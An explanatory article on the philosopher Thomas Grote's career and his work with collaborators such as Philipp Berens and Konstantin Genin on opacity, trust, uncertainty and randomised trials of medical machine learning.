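# Thomas Grote, philosopher of machine learning: career, collaborators and work

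## Who is Thomas Grote, and where has he worked?

Thomas Grote is a philosopher of machine learning who writes mostly about medicine. In most of his papers, he asks what doctors and patients may reasonably believe based on a computer's output, and what they owe each other when they act on it. He joined the University of Tübingen, in south-west Germany, in August 2016, first at its ethics centre and later as one of the philosophers in a large machine learning research cluster. By June 2026 he had moved to the Technical University of Nuremberg.

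### The basic terms

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. Doctors look for this damage in photographs of the retina. Suppose a clinic buys a program to do the same job. Its developers took thousands of photographs that eye specialists had already graded, and an algorithm adjusted the program's internal numbers until its outputs matched the specialists' grades as closely as possible. This program is a machine learning model because its rule for turning inputs into predictions comes from data, rather than from a programmer writing instructions such as "count the small red dots".

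The clinic's ophthalmologist can point to the bleeding that led to her diagnosis. The model returns a score, and its rule may consist of millions of numbers, few of which stand for anything a doctor would recognise. Philosophers call the difficulty of finding out why a model gave a particular output opacity. This difficulty becomes urgent when the ophthalmologist and the model disagree. She has epistemic authority, meaning that her patients have good reason to accept her judgement because of her training and record. Grote and the data scientist Philipp Berens examined whether a model can acquire such authority or weaken hers, which is a question in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief.

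A model is reliable to the extent that the clinic can count on it for correct outputs in the conditions where the clinic uses it. Robustness is narrower. Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher who worked with Grote in Tübingen, describes it in a summary of their joint paper as the relative stability of a "target" under specific interventions on a "modifier". In the retinal case, the target might be the share of photographs that the model grades correctly, and the modifier might be the camera. If the clinic changes its camera and the share hardly drops, the model is robust to that change, though it may still fail when the patients are younger or the lighting is worse. A robust model can also be unreliable because it is often wrong, as when it gets a third of the photographs wrong with every camera.

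Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test or decision correctly identifies. A model with a sensitivity of 90 per cent for diabetic eye disease flags 90 of every 100 patients who have it. Suppose the model finds 95 in 100 cases in one ethnic group and 80 in 100 in another. Fairness metrics are statistical conditions for judging whether a model treats groups alike, and this model fails the one that requires equal sensitivity.

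A model can do well on stored photographs without improving anyone's sight. To test whether it improves sight, researchers can run a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns patients to an examination with the model or an ordinary one. The most recent work uses the term "foundation model" for a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, which could include grading retinas.

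### From shared emotions to assistance systems

Grote began his doctorate in the winter semester of 2011/12 at the University of Würzburg's Graduate School of the Humanities, according to the university's profile *Grote, Thomas*. His main supervisor was Karl Mertens, who held a chair in practical philosophy there. Grote submitted his thesis, *Geteilte Emotionen* ("Shared Emotions"), in April 2015 and defended it on 13 November of that year. It was released on 28 October 2016, according to the university library's record.

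Grote's thesis, *Geteilte Emotionen* (2016), is about what it means for several people to share an emotion. It starts with commuters on a platform in Frankfurt on a Friday evening, whose train is half an hour late and then does not come at all. One passenger makes a spiteful remark about the railway, others join in, and the strangers become a group with a grievance. People readily speak of a group's anger, but it is hard to account for in metaphysics, because on the usual view only individuals have mental states, and an emotion in particular seems to need a body to feel it, which a group lacks. Grote thinks the easy answer, that each commuter is angry separately, misses the phenomenon, since sharing a feeling is by definition different from each person having one.

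He was also dissatisfied with existing theories of collective intentionality, which try to explain how people believe, want or intend something together. He examined John Searle's general theory, Michael Bratman's account of joint action in terms of plans and Margaret Gilbert's account of collective guilt. He objected that social philosophy and the philosophy of emotion had become too intellectualist to capture what a shared emotional experience is like, and his own model gives bodily interaction a much larger role. Little of this is visible in his later publications. He came to machine learning from social philosophy and the philosophy of mind, although many of his later papers have a scientist as co-author.

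Grote changed subject when he joined the International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW, after its German name) at Tübingen in August 2016. His task there was to analyse the ethical pitfalls of using cognitive assistance systems at work. The IZEW's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2016* (2017), introduces him as a new colleague with a Würzburg doctorate on group emotions, so he is certainly the same Thomas Grote.

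The project behind the post was KoBeLU, a "context-conscious learning environment" that Germany's federal research ministry funded from August 2016 to July 2019. The IZEW explains in *KoBeLU* that vocational training often conveys abstract knowledge with no direct practical relevance and ignores how the individual learns. The partners wanted to build a system that would take account of this. They included computer scientists from Stuttgart and Offenburg, the car maker Audi, the parts maker Mahle and a non-profit company that runs workshops and residential homes. Interaktive Technologien's *KoBeLU*, a German-language account of the project, describes how the system guided users with real-time projections at the place where they were working. The users were trainees, students and residents of the homes.

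The planned technologies included emotion recognition, augmented reality and game elements, all meant to keep learners successful and motivated. Emotion recognition was the part of the project closest to Grote's thesis, and it also illustrates the ethical problems. A system that detects a trainee's mood and chooses the next task to suit it may well keep him motivated. But it also collects data on him that an employer might want, and it makes choices about pace and order that he could have made himself. The IZEW accordingly named autonomy, data protection and privacy as the project's ethical questions.

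A smaller piece of work, on privacy nudges, also concerned autonomy. A nudge is a design feature that steers people towards a choice without removing the others, and a privacy nudge steers them towards giving away less personal data. Between June 2019 and August 2021 the IZEW prepared an ethical assessment of such nudges for a client in Kassel. According to the University of Tübingen's *Ethisches Gutachten Privacy Nudging*, the work began with an analysis of the problem and later included ethical advice during the evaluation of a demonstrator. Schöbel, Schomberg and colleagues (2022), in *Zum Datenschutz gestupst*, then published a chapter on how to design privacy nudges in light of ethical and legal guidelines, with Grote as the fourth of seven authors. He leaves the chapter off the publication list on his website, which suggests that he regards it as a sideline.

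### Philosophers in a machine learning cluster

Grote next worked at the Cluster of Excellence "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science", a research network at Tübingen funded by the German Research Foundation. He probably moved there around the end of KoBeLU in 2019. The IZEW now lists him under *Former Members*, with KoBeLU as his only project.

The cluster had its own philosophy group, the Ethics and Philosophy Lab. The University of Tübingen's profile *Thomas Grote* gives Grote's address as the AI Research Building, so the lab's members did not simply visit from the philosophy department. Wolfgang Spohn, a senior professor in that department who works on epistemology, logic and the philosophy of science, mentored them, according to the University of Tübingen's *Philosophy of Science*. Spohn, the philosopher Konstantin Genin and the machine learning researcher Bob Williamson have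 also jointly supervised a doctoral student in the cluster who works on algorithmic fairness.

The first of two funded projects was AITE ("Artificial Intelligence, Trustworthiness and Explainability"), a joint project of the lab and the IZEW, Grote's old institute. According to the university's *Artificial Intelligence, Trustworthiness and Explainability*, a panel chose it in February 2020 as one of ten projects in a programme on responsible AI run by the Baden-Württemberg Stiftung, a regional foundation. The philosopher Eric Raidl led the project, which ran from November 2020 to October 2023, and Grote was one of its coordinators.

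AITE began from the question of whether an image classifier that labels a picture "train" has detected the train or only the rails. If it has detected only the rails, it will mislabel a picture of empty track. The retinal model could fail in the same way if most of the diseased eyes in its data came from one hospital whose camera leaves a mark in the corner. The university's research database lists three subprojects under *Artificial Intelligence, Trustworthiness & Explainability*. One was to draw on epistemology and the philosophy of science for norms that an explanation of a model's output has to meet. Another was to work out moral norms for such explanations, starting from a classification of morally loaded cases. The third was to examine trust, including the open question of whether explanations support it. A patient may trust a drug whose mechanism nobody understands, and a persuasive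 explanation can lead people to trust a bad model.

The second project, which runs from 2022 to 2028, is much larger and mainly technical. According to the University of Tübingen's *Safe AI systems and their certification in the healthcare sector* (2021), the Carl Zeiss Foundation is giving five million euros over six years for "Certification and Foundations of Safe Machine Learning Systems in Healthcare", with Matthias Hein as spokesperson. The university hospital's departments of radiology and ophthalmology are partners, and the inspection company TÜV SÜD is helping to develop certification protocols.

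The University of Tübingen's *Certification and Foundations of Safe Machine Learning Systems in Healthcare* describes safety as a set of properties that may conflict. A safe system should cope with changes in its input, whether natural or made by an attacker. It should measure its own uncertainty and call in a human when necessary. It should also explain its decisions to clinicians and patients, protect patients' data and avoid bias or at least make it visible. The researchers want to study the trade-offs in medical prototypes and then build tools for companies and the bodies that certify medical devices. They have also taken on the awkward problem of certifying an update to a system that is already running.

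Grote's part in this project is less clear, since he has no named role in the plan or the grant announcement. The firm evidence for his involvement is indirect. Freiesleben reports in *Dr. Timo Freiesleben* that the Carl Zeiss Foundation funded his postdoctoral post in the Tübingen cluster, and that he collaborated there with Grote. The money very likely came from this project, and the papers the two wrote on robustness and reliability closely fit its aims. Grote was therefore a contributor to its philosophical side, but there is no public evidence that he was one of its leaders.

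He also organised a workshop called "Philosophy of Science meets Machine Learning" with Raidl and Thilo Hagendorff, who was then a colleague in the cluster. Lena Kästner spoke there, and the research group she heads, Explainable Intelligent Systems, reports that the discussion kept returning to core concepts such as understanding, explanation, prediction and causal inference. The programme also covered researchers' moral responsibilities and the influence of funding structures on research.

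### The collaborators

Grote lists 24 recent or forthcoming works on his website, seven of which he wrote alone. His most frequent co-author is Berens, with five. Berens is a Tübingen data scientist and neuroscientist whose research includes the retina, so the example of diabetic eye disease is close to his own field. Genin, a philosopher of science with an interest in statistics, co-wrote three, including a critique of how researchers run trials of medical AI. Geoff Keeling, a philosopher who has worked on AI ethics at Google, wrote two papers with Grote on fairness in medicine.

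Grote also wrote two works with Freiesleben, who has since moved to LMU Munich as a postdoctoral researcher in Tom Sterkenburg's project on the epistemology of machine learning. He wrote two on machine learning in public health with Alex Broadbent, a philosopher of medicine and epidemiology. He wrote another two with Oliver Buchholz, one on prediction and explanation in social science and one on public health. Emily Sullivan, who studies what scientists can understand through opaque models, wrote a survey of reliability with Grote and Genin. Hagendorff, who co-organised the workshop, now leads an independent research group at the University of Stuttgart, where he studies AI ethics and the behaviour of language models.

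### The move to Nuremberg

Grote announced on his website that he had "recently moved" to the Technical University of Nuremberg as part of Claire Vernade's group. He gives no date or job title, but the notice was up by June 2026. The University of Tübingen's directory entry, *Dr. Thomas Grote*, still listed him in the cluster in August. His own statement is better evidence, since university directories are often slow to record departures.

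Vernade is a machine learning researcher who works on reinforcement learning and bandit problems, in which a program has to find out by trial which of several options gives the best results. Grote is therefore again a philosopher in a group of machine learning researchers. Tübingen has also been looking for a tenure-track professor of the philosophy of machine learning for science, with applications due by 30 September 2026. That post is in the Department of Philosophy, according to PhilJobs' *Tenure-Track Professor for Philosophy of Machine Learning for Science*.

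## What did he and Philipp Berens argue about doctors who rely on machine learning?

Grote and Berens published their first joint paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2020. By then, several well-publicised studies had reported models that matched specialists at recognising skin cancer and eye disease in images, and many people in medicine expected such models to make doctors faster and more accurate. Grote and Berens accepted that accuracy might well improve, but they argued that a doctor who receives a diagnosis from an opaque model often can't judge whether that particular diagnosis is right. Grote was the main author, and Berens wrote the section on how the technology works.

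### When doctor and model disagree

Grote and Berens had doubts about the studies that compare machine learning models with doctors. In a well-known comparison on skin cancer, dermatologists had to judge quickly and from images alone. In a clinic they would also examine and question the patient, consult colleagues and revise their first guess, so a model that outperforms them in such a study may still be a poor substitute for a dermatologist. But doctors do need help with diagnosis, and Grote and Berens cite a US estimate that diagnostic errors affect about 5 per cent of adults who seek care and contribute to about 10 per cent of patient deaths.

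In their main example, a clinician is 80 per cent confident that a patient has one skin disease, and the model reports a different one with similar confidence. They ask whether she should wake her superior. Philosophers call a conflict between two equally competent judges "peer disagreement", and they are divided on how to respond to it. On the equal weight view, the clinician should become less confident, since her peer is as likely to be right as she is. On the steadfast view, she may keep her opinion. Grote and Berens infer that, on the equal weight view, she should defer to the model. That inference is too strong, because giving both diagnoses equal weight would leave her undecided, which is a good reason to wake her superior.

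Two doctors could try to settle the matter by exchanging reasons. Grote and Berens draw on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people are bad at checking their own arguments but good at finding mistakes in other people's. A clinician can't have this exchange with the model because the model is opaque. Some of the opacity comes from company secrecy, which regulators could end, and some from doctors' lack of technical knowledge, which training could reduce. But much of it comes from the model's mathematical complexity, which neither remedy would address.

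The model's confidence scores don't help much either. They are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that 80 per cent of diagnoses scored 0.8 are correct. If the clinician's confidence and the model's were both calibrated, she could follow whichever was higher. But deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most image recognition, tend to be overconfident, and a person who feels 80 per cent sure may be right much more or less often than that.

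Grote and Berens then connect this to epistemic authority through a principle from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker. Roughly, I may take your word for something if I recognise that you are well placed to know it, and better placed than I am, and I know of no evidence against what you say. A junior doctor can often recognise that a renowned specialist is in this position. She can't recognise this of an opaque and overconfident model, but she still has some reason to defer to it, because it learned from the judgements of many specialists. Her authority suffers because she can neither dismiss the model's diagnosis nor properly rely on it.

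### A disputed photograph

Suppose an ophthalmologist sees no disease in a retinal photograph, but the model classifies it as diseased. She can look again, check the quality of the photograph and examine the eye. She can also consider whether the patient resembles the people the developers tested the model on. She may have a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the regions with the most influence on the output. But she can't tell from the heatmap whether the model responded to a tiny haemorrhage or a speck of dust on the lens.

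She can look up the model's overall accuracy, but that isn't enough to work out how likely the model is to be right when it disagrees with her. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, and that the model flags 90 of them along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Half of its flags are then wrong. Suppose also that she misses the disease in 20 per cent of the patients who have it and clears 95 per cent of the healthy ones. If her errors are independent of the model's, she will clear 18 of the 90 diseased patients it flags and about 86 of the 90 healthy ones. So when the model reports disease and she sees none, the model is right in about 18 cases out of 104, or 17 per cent. But their errors probably aren't independent, since the model learned from specialists like her and they may all struggle with the same photographs. She can't work out the real figure unless someone has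 measured how often she and the model err together.

Even a 17 per cent chance of a disease that can cause blindness justifies another examination. The ophthalmologist can gather evidence that the model doesn't have, so she should make the decision, but she shouldn't simply overrule the model.

Grote and Berens worry that fear of blame will push doctors to defer to the model. A doctor who follows the model when it is wrong can point to its good record, but one who wrongly overrules it appears to have ignored evidence. This encourages defensive medicine, in which doctors choose what protects them from blame even when something else would be better for the patient.

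It is also hard to say who should answer for an error. The company built the model, the hospital may have pressed the ophthalmologist to use it, and she made the final decision. Grote and Berens think medicine may need a notion of shared responsibility for such cases, though they admit it is unclear how the law would apply one. In this case, it seems fair for her to answer for skipping a second examination she had time to do, and for the company or the hospital to answer for a fault she could not have detected.

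### Patients and the definition of disease

In the 2020 paper, Grote and Berens also discuss the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall's worry about paternalism. A model that ranks treatments by how long patients survive puts length of life first, although a patient might prefer a shorter life with less suffering. Grote and Berens agree and add that opacity makes the problem worse. A patient can hardly give informed consent if nobody can tell her how certain the diagnosis is or what it is based on. Explanations might not solve this, because an explanation precise enough for a data scientist will be useless to most patients, and a simple one may omit something important.

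Some patients also face a higher risk of error than others. A model trained mostly on data from middle-aged Westerners may do worse for people with East Asian ancestry, and a model for skin disease may do worse on dark skin. More diverse data would help, but privacy law restricts the sharing of health data, often for good reasons. Grote and Berens suggest testing models separately on different groups, and suggest that a second opinion from another doctor could become mandatory for patients for whom a model works less well.

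Their most original argument is about the norms of evidence in diagnosis. Some philosophers define disease as biological dysfunction, while others think the concept depends partly on values, such as a view about who should get treatment. Grote and Berens side with the second group, at least for clinical practice. The labels a model learns from therefore contain value judgements, and a hospital that buys the model adopts them too. It might, for example, adopt another country's threshold for diagnosing a mental disorder without any of its doctors noticing. The more the doctors defer to the model, think in its categories and record data in the format it needs, the more established the new threshold becomes.

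Grote and Berens compare this with evidence-based medicine, the movement that ranks kinds of medical evidence and puts randomised trials near the top. It too standardised what counts as a good reason for a diagnosis or treatment. But it developed within medicine, whereas technology companies and computer scientists have developed much of machine learning.

### From rivals to collaborators

The clinician in the 2020 paper has to choose between her own diagnosis and the model's. In *Where Algorithms and People Are Allies* (2021), Grote criticised the early studies for setting up a contest between doctors and algorithms when researchers agreed that the algorithms should support doctors. Doctors and models might catch each other's mistakes, because models do badly on data unlike their training data and doctors are bad at calculating risks. He proposed that explanations of a model's output succeed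 if doctor and model together make better diagnoses than either alone. Above all, the explanations should help doctors find the model's errors. They could also teach novices, who are especially prone to accept an algorithm's wrong diagnosis, where to look in an image.

Grote and Berens (2022), in *How competitors become collaborators*, examined why doctors rely too much on algorithms. They identified four factors: false expectations, miscalibrated uncertainties, a lack of explanations and the "socio-technical context", meaning the people, routines and equipment around the algorithm. This diagnosis is broader than the one in 2020, which rested mainly on opacity and the fear of blame. It also has different practical consequences, because better explanations won't help much if the real problem is exaggerated sales claims or too little time with each patient. They concluded that successful collaboration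 would require doctors to adjust as well.

Their next joint paper, *Uncertainty, Evidence, and the Integration of Machine Learning into Medical Practice* (2023), treats opacity as one source of uncertainty among several. Researchers don't yet adequately understand the theory of deep learning, the models have vulnerabilities, and the medical data they rely on may be poor. A doctor who could follow every step of a model's calculation would still have reason to doubt the result if the specialists who labelled the training images had made mistakes.

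### Can a doctor trust a black box?

The 2020 argument assumes that a doctor can't properly assess a model that she can't see into. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma reject this assumption. They defend "computational reliabilism", the view that people are justified in believing a system's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a program for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable in this sense, hospital staff may believe its results without knowing how it works. Developers can find evidence of reliability outside the program by checking its results against known solutions and experimental data, testing its robustness, looking at how earlier implementations fared and drawing on expert judgement.

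Their main argument against relying on transparency is that it leads to a regress. To explain a black box A, developers typically use a second program P, which might produce a heatmap. The heatmap gives the doctor the impression that she understands A, but that impression is justified only if P represents A correctly. P is opaque too, so she has the same problem with P that she had with A.

Durán and Jongsma don't conclude that doctors should do whatever a reliable model recommends. Suppose a model detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups put safety first, and the prediction doesn't settle which of them is right. On responsibility, Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners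 without fully understanding them. They also argue that the threat to patients' autonomy comes from a lack of choice, not from opacity. This is a good objection to the 2020 paper, since a model could offer a patient one treatment or several, whether or not it is opaque.

Grote responded in a commentary, *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know*, which he confined to the epistemic side of their paper. He recommended uncertainty quantification, or estimating how uncertain a model's individual outputs are. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) had similarly argued in *Second opinion needed* that such estimates could allow a model to abstain from difficult cases. The ophthalmologist can't tell from a model's good average performance which photographs it gets wrong, but a warning that its output for a particular photograph is uncertain would give her a reason to put more weight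 on her own judgement.

In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) accepted the suggestion and treated uncertainty quantification as one more indicator of reliability. They noted that, on Grote's own account, it isn't enough by itself. They also said their list of indicators had never been complete.

This makes their view more plausible but also harder to pin down. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, complained that they hadn't said how to apply the indicators to medical models or how accurate and robust a model has to be. He also criticised their formal definition, which amounts to the following inequality:

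P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy, given an unreliable process that was right by luck)

If the unreliable process is right half the time, a model that is right 55 per cent of the time would pass, and no doctor should rely on such a model. Durán and Jongsma could answer that the indicators, not the inequality, are supposed to set the standard, but then they need the thresholds that Grote asked for.

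Their best reply to Grote is still the regress, since a doctor needs evidence that an explanation is reliable before she can learn anything from it. But they say that their account doesn't require transparency and then describe it as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. Funer (2022) takes a position between them in *The Deception of Certainty*. He thinks that accuracy is often sufficient, but that many medical decisions also require transparency, because a doctor's advice is legitimate only if she could give the patient her reasons.

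### Models that doctors can understand

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote also asks why anyone should object to opaque models when doctors accept drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. He answers that opacity is a problem only when it gets in the way of some purpose. In medicine, it can make it hard to tell whether a model will work outside the conditions it was trained in, and it can worsen the decisions doctors make with a model's help. He cites a study of models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy, many of which relied on text markers, image edges or the position of the patient's shoulders instead of signs of disease. He also cites a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the photographs taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

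He largely shares Durán and Jongsma's doubts about heatmaps. In one experiment, researchers compared the heatmaps of a trained network with those of an untrained network whose internal numbers were random. The heatmaps often looked much the same, so they can't have shown what the trained network had learned. Even with an accurate heatmap, the ophthalmologist still has to work out what is in the marked region. If the region means nothing to her, she can't tell whether the model has made a mistake or found a sign of disease that doctors have missed.

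Grote therefore prefers models designed to be easier to understand. The regress is less of a problem with these models, because the doctor doesn't need a second program to explain the first. He doubts that very simple models, such as short decision trees, can compete with deep learning on medical images, so he favours hybrids. His main example is a deep learning model for mammograms that compares a suspicious region with typical images of the edges of lesions. It learned these images with the help of radiologists' markings. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1, the radiologists in the study scored 0.91 and the model scored about 0.84.

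Grote describes this as close to the radiologists, but a gap of that size could mean many missed cancers or unnecessary biopsies in a screening programme. He also notes that it is unclear how the model compares with an unconstrained deep learning model, so nobody knows how much accuracy was lost by making it more interpretable. Durán and Jongsma suspect that interpretable models may defeat the purpose of using AI at all. Grote replies that benchmark scores can overstate how well complex models perform, and that in medicine he would rather have a model whose behaviour is stable and reasonably well understood than one that is very accurate in some conditions and fails badly in others. That seems right if the loss of accuracy is small, but a large loss would mean more wrong diagnoses in exchange for the doctor's understanding of the model.

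The paper also revises the 2020 argument in two ways. Grote no longer treats doctor and model simply as peers, because some models, such as those that predict kidney failure from health records, use far more information than a doctor could weigh. He also thinks explanations of individual outputs would burden patients, who should instead get general information about how the model works from a consent form or their doctor.

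In *A paradigm shift?*, Grote and Berens (2024) extended the discussion to large language models, general-purpose models that some researchers expect to replace single-purpose medical ones. They thought the old problems of trust, transparency, autonomy and responsibility would persist and become more complicated. They also saw new difficulties in testing these models clinically and warned that corporate interests could prevent researchers from reproducing one another's results. For instance, if a company withdraws the model used in a study, nobody can repeat the study.

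### How doctors have behaved with AI

Later research on how doctors respond to a model's advice is more mixed. In a doctoral thesis, Rosenbacke (2025) distinguishes several errors that doctors can make with AI. In the retinal case, the ophthalmologist makes a "false conflict" error if she rightly thinks the eye is healthy but gives way to a model that is wrong. She makes a "true conflict" error if she is wrong and ignores a model that is right, and a "false confirmation" error if both are wrong and their agreement reassures her. Grote and Berens were mostly concerned with false conflict errors.

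There is good evidence that this error occurs. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes a study in which highly trained pathologists under severe time pressure abandoned their own correct assessments and followed wrong advice from an AI. So experience doesn't fully protect doctors, although non-specialists are the most likely to accept a wrong classification. Users who thought a system more beneficial also agreed with its errors more often, which fits what Grote and Berens wrote about false expectations.

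But doctors also ignore good advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* reports a 2023 experiment in which radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries reviewed 50 cases with head CT scans. Too little reliance on the AI did more damage than too much. The 2020 argument can partly account for this, since a mistaken doctor has little cause to change her mind when a model's output comes without reasons. Grote and Berens mentioned dogmatism as a danger, but they put much more emphasis on deference, and on this evidence that emphasis was one-sided.

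Research has not given much support to the hope that explanations would help doctors catch errors. A review by Rosenbacke found that clinicians trusted AI more when it came with explanations, but that the explanations could lead them to rely on it too much. This supports the caution about heatmaps in *The Allure of Simplicity* more than Grote's optimism in 2021.

It is harder to say whether doctors have lost epistemic authority. According to the systematic review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, most authors expect physicians to keep both their authority and their responsibility, but the review surveys opinion, not what has happened in clinics. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* concedes that a radiologist's expertise is often as opaque to colleagues as a model is, but argues that the two still differ in how they can be questioned and held accountable.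 This supports the contrast Grote and Berens drew in 2020. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that a radiologist who routinely uses AI may gradually become less proficient without it, though it presents this as a concern, not an established effect. Defensive medicine is difficult to study because a doctor who defers to a model may be afraid of blame, short of time or convinced that it is right.

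Grote's demand that models signal their uncertainty has gained support, including from one of his critics. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma call epistemic humility, the readiness to acknowledge and share the limits of one's knowledge, a condition for collaboration between humans and AI. A 2026 Medical Economics article, *MIT researchers say 'humble' artificial intelligence systems could prevent medical errors*, describes a framework that flags cases where a model's certainty exceeds the evidence and prompts the doctor to order particular tests or consult a specialist. Given the head CT experiment, researchers will need to check that such warnings don't also lead doctors to ignore the model when it is right.

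## How does he think medical AI should be tested, and when is it fair?

Grote thinks researchers should test a medical model on real patients, with doctors using it as they would in ordinary practice. In 2021 he published two papers on randomised controlled trials of medical AI, one on method with Konstantin Genin and one on ethics, which he wrote alone. In 2022 he and Geoff Keeling published two papers on fairness, which also consider the decisions doctors make with a model, not only the model's performance.

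### Why stored images aren't enough

In most of the studies that made medical AI famous, researchers measured a model's accuracy on a set of labelled images and asked a few specialists to classify the same images. If the model did about as well as the specialists, the researchers treated it as validated. In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, Genin and Grote (2021) list the problems reviewers had found with this method. The studies made specialists judge from images alone, as Grote and Berens had complained, and the median study compared the model with only four specialists.

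A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better care. Suppose the retinal model finds ten cases that the ophthalmologist missed. This doesn't improve anyone's sight if those patients can't get treatment, or if she would have found the damage at their next visit, in time to treat it. Testing the model on stored photographs can't show whether it improves care, because the patients in them have already had whatever care they were going to get.

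Accuracy can also drop in the clinic. One team reported that AI did better than doctors at diagnosing childhood cataracts from stored data. In a later randomised trial in eye clinics, AI was less accurate than senior consultants.

### What can go wrong in a trial

Random assignment stops the patients who get AI-assisted care from being systematically younger, richer or healthier than the rest. Genin and Grote accept this standard argument for randomizing, but they are interested in biases that arise after assignment, many of which come from the doctors.

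When they wrote, the cardiologist Eric Topol had counted only seven completed trials, five of them on endoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the inside of the body with a camera. Most had many patients but only four to eight doctors. With so few doctors, one doctor's skill can be mistaken for an effect of the model, a problem known as the physician effect. If three senior and three junior doctors are randomly split into two groups of three, one group will always have more seniors, and one time in ten it will have all three.

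Experience also changes how doctors respond to a model. In an experiment with dermatologists, the less experienced ones tended to accept the model's diagnosis even when they had been very confident of their own, and they benefited significantly from its help. Experienced dermatologists gained little. They rarely gave up a diagnosis they were confident of, and when they did, they tended to switch to a wrong one. A trial with mostly junior doctors in the AI group would therefore overstate how much the model helps senior doctors.

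Genin and Grote recommend assigning patients to doctors first, then randomly choosing, for each patient, whether the doctor gets the model's help. Each doctor's results with the model can then be compared with her own results without it. This is a clear improvement, though a doctor may apply what she learns from the model to patients she treats without it, and the trial would then underestimate the model's benefit.

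Another problem is the John Henry effect: doctors in the comparison group may try harder because they are competing with a machine. The effect is named after the railway worker of American folklore who worked himself to death trying to beat a steam drill. The usual remedy is blinding, which keeps doctors from knowing which group a patient is in, but doctors generally notice whether a computer is helping them.

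Pu Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in a 2020 trial of a model that marks polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, during a colonoscopy. For the comparison group, they built a sham system that marked bubbles, faeces and wrinkles in the gut wall. In both groups, a senior colleague watched the alerts on a separate screen and pointed them out to the operating doctor with a laser. Genin and Grote object that the trial compared doctors helped by the model with doctors subjected to "algorithmic sabotage". They argue that this comparison exaggerates the model's benefit and puts patients at needless risk.

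They suggest several alternatives. A human expert in another room could produce the alerts for the comparison group, while a third group receives no alerts. A senior colleague could supervise the comparison group, which would be a severe test because the model would have to outperform two doctors working together. Or the model could assist with every patient but vary at random how much it intervenes, though this would show only whether more help from the model is better than less.

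Short trials mostly cover the period when doctors are still getting used to the model and don't yet know how severely it grades disease. Later they may learn to ignore it or rely on it too much, and juniors who train with it may never develop the skill of the doctors in the original trial. Genin and Grote therefore want trials that run for more than a few weeks and track how the model's effect changes.

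Patients can also drop out of a trial in a way that favours the model. In Thailand, Google Health's retinal model rejected more than a fifth of the images from eleven clinics, and poor internet connections delayed others. Genin and Grote point out that if this had happened in a randomised trial, patients from well-equipped clinics would have been overrepresented in the AI group, and they would probably have been richer too. Researchers can guard against this with an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in their randomly assigned group, whether or not the system accepted their photograph.

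Genin and Grote also worry about surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for patients' health. Wang's model increased the detection of small polyps, but it is debatable whether finding these prevents cancer, and finding them can lead to biopsies and other harmful treatment. A diagnostic model also doesn't treat patients, and the doctor who does may ignore it or might have chosen the same treatment without it. So researchers should measure patients' health and also find out how the model changed doctors' decisions, if necessary by observing them at work as an ethnographer would.

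### Equipoise, consent and fair selection

In *Randomised controlled trials in medical AI* (2021), Grote argued that AI trials need different methods from drug trials and that these differences create ethical problems. He discussed these problems under the principles of clinical equipoise, informed consent and fairness.

Equipoise is genuine uncertainty among experts about which of two treatments is better, and it makes assigning patients at random acceptable. The sham polyp alerts show how easily a trial can violate it, since no expert thinks that pointing a laser at bubbles improves a doctor's work. Consent is also difficult, as Grote and Berens had noted, because few patients could follow a technical account of the model. Fairness also depends on who takes part. If a trial recruits only at well-equipped university hospitals, nobody learns whether the model is safe for patients elsewhere.

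Investigators have since run into similar problems. *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials* draws on the experience of people who ran trials of autonomous AI for diabetic eye screening, including the first that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded. They agreed that the NIH's seven principles of research ethics apply to AI, but it was unclear how to handle consent, select participants and balance benefits and risks.

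In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, a panel of experts agreed that researchers should document a model's training data, fix outcomes in advance and check performance across populations. The panellists disagreed on how much autonomous AI differs from other medical interventions, and they saw many of the problems as old ones in clinical research. This somewhat weakens Grote's contrast between AI trials and drug trials. But that contrast is clearest in the physician and John Henry effects, which an autonomous system largely avoids because it makes its diagnosis without a doctor.

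### From seven trials to 106,000 women

Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, found 41 trials up to October 2021, 36 of which had appeared since the start of 2019. They used a broader definition than Topol, including weight-loss apps and systems for adjusting insulin doses, which explains part of the increase from seven.

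The median trial had 294 participants, and just over half of the trials took place at a single site. None met all eleven criteria in the reporting guideline for AI trials. In 38 of the 41, the researchers didn't analyse the model's errors. In 38, they didn't assess poor or missing input data, and readers would need that information to spot the kind of bias Genin and Grote feared in the Thai case. Only 11 reported participants' race or ethnicity.

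Plana and colleagues count 34 of the trials as measuring clinical outcomes, so the trials seem to do better on outcomes. However, the 34 include Wang's trials of polyp detection, and the number of polyps found is a surrogate outcome by Genin and Grote's standard. According to Laborjournal's *AI in Medicine* (2025), a later review found 86 trials, most of them too small or methodologically questionable.

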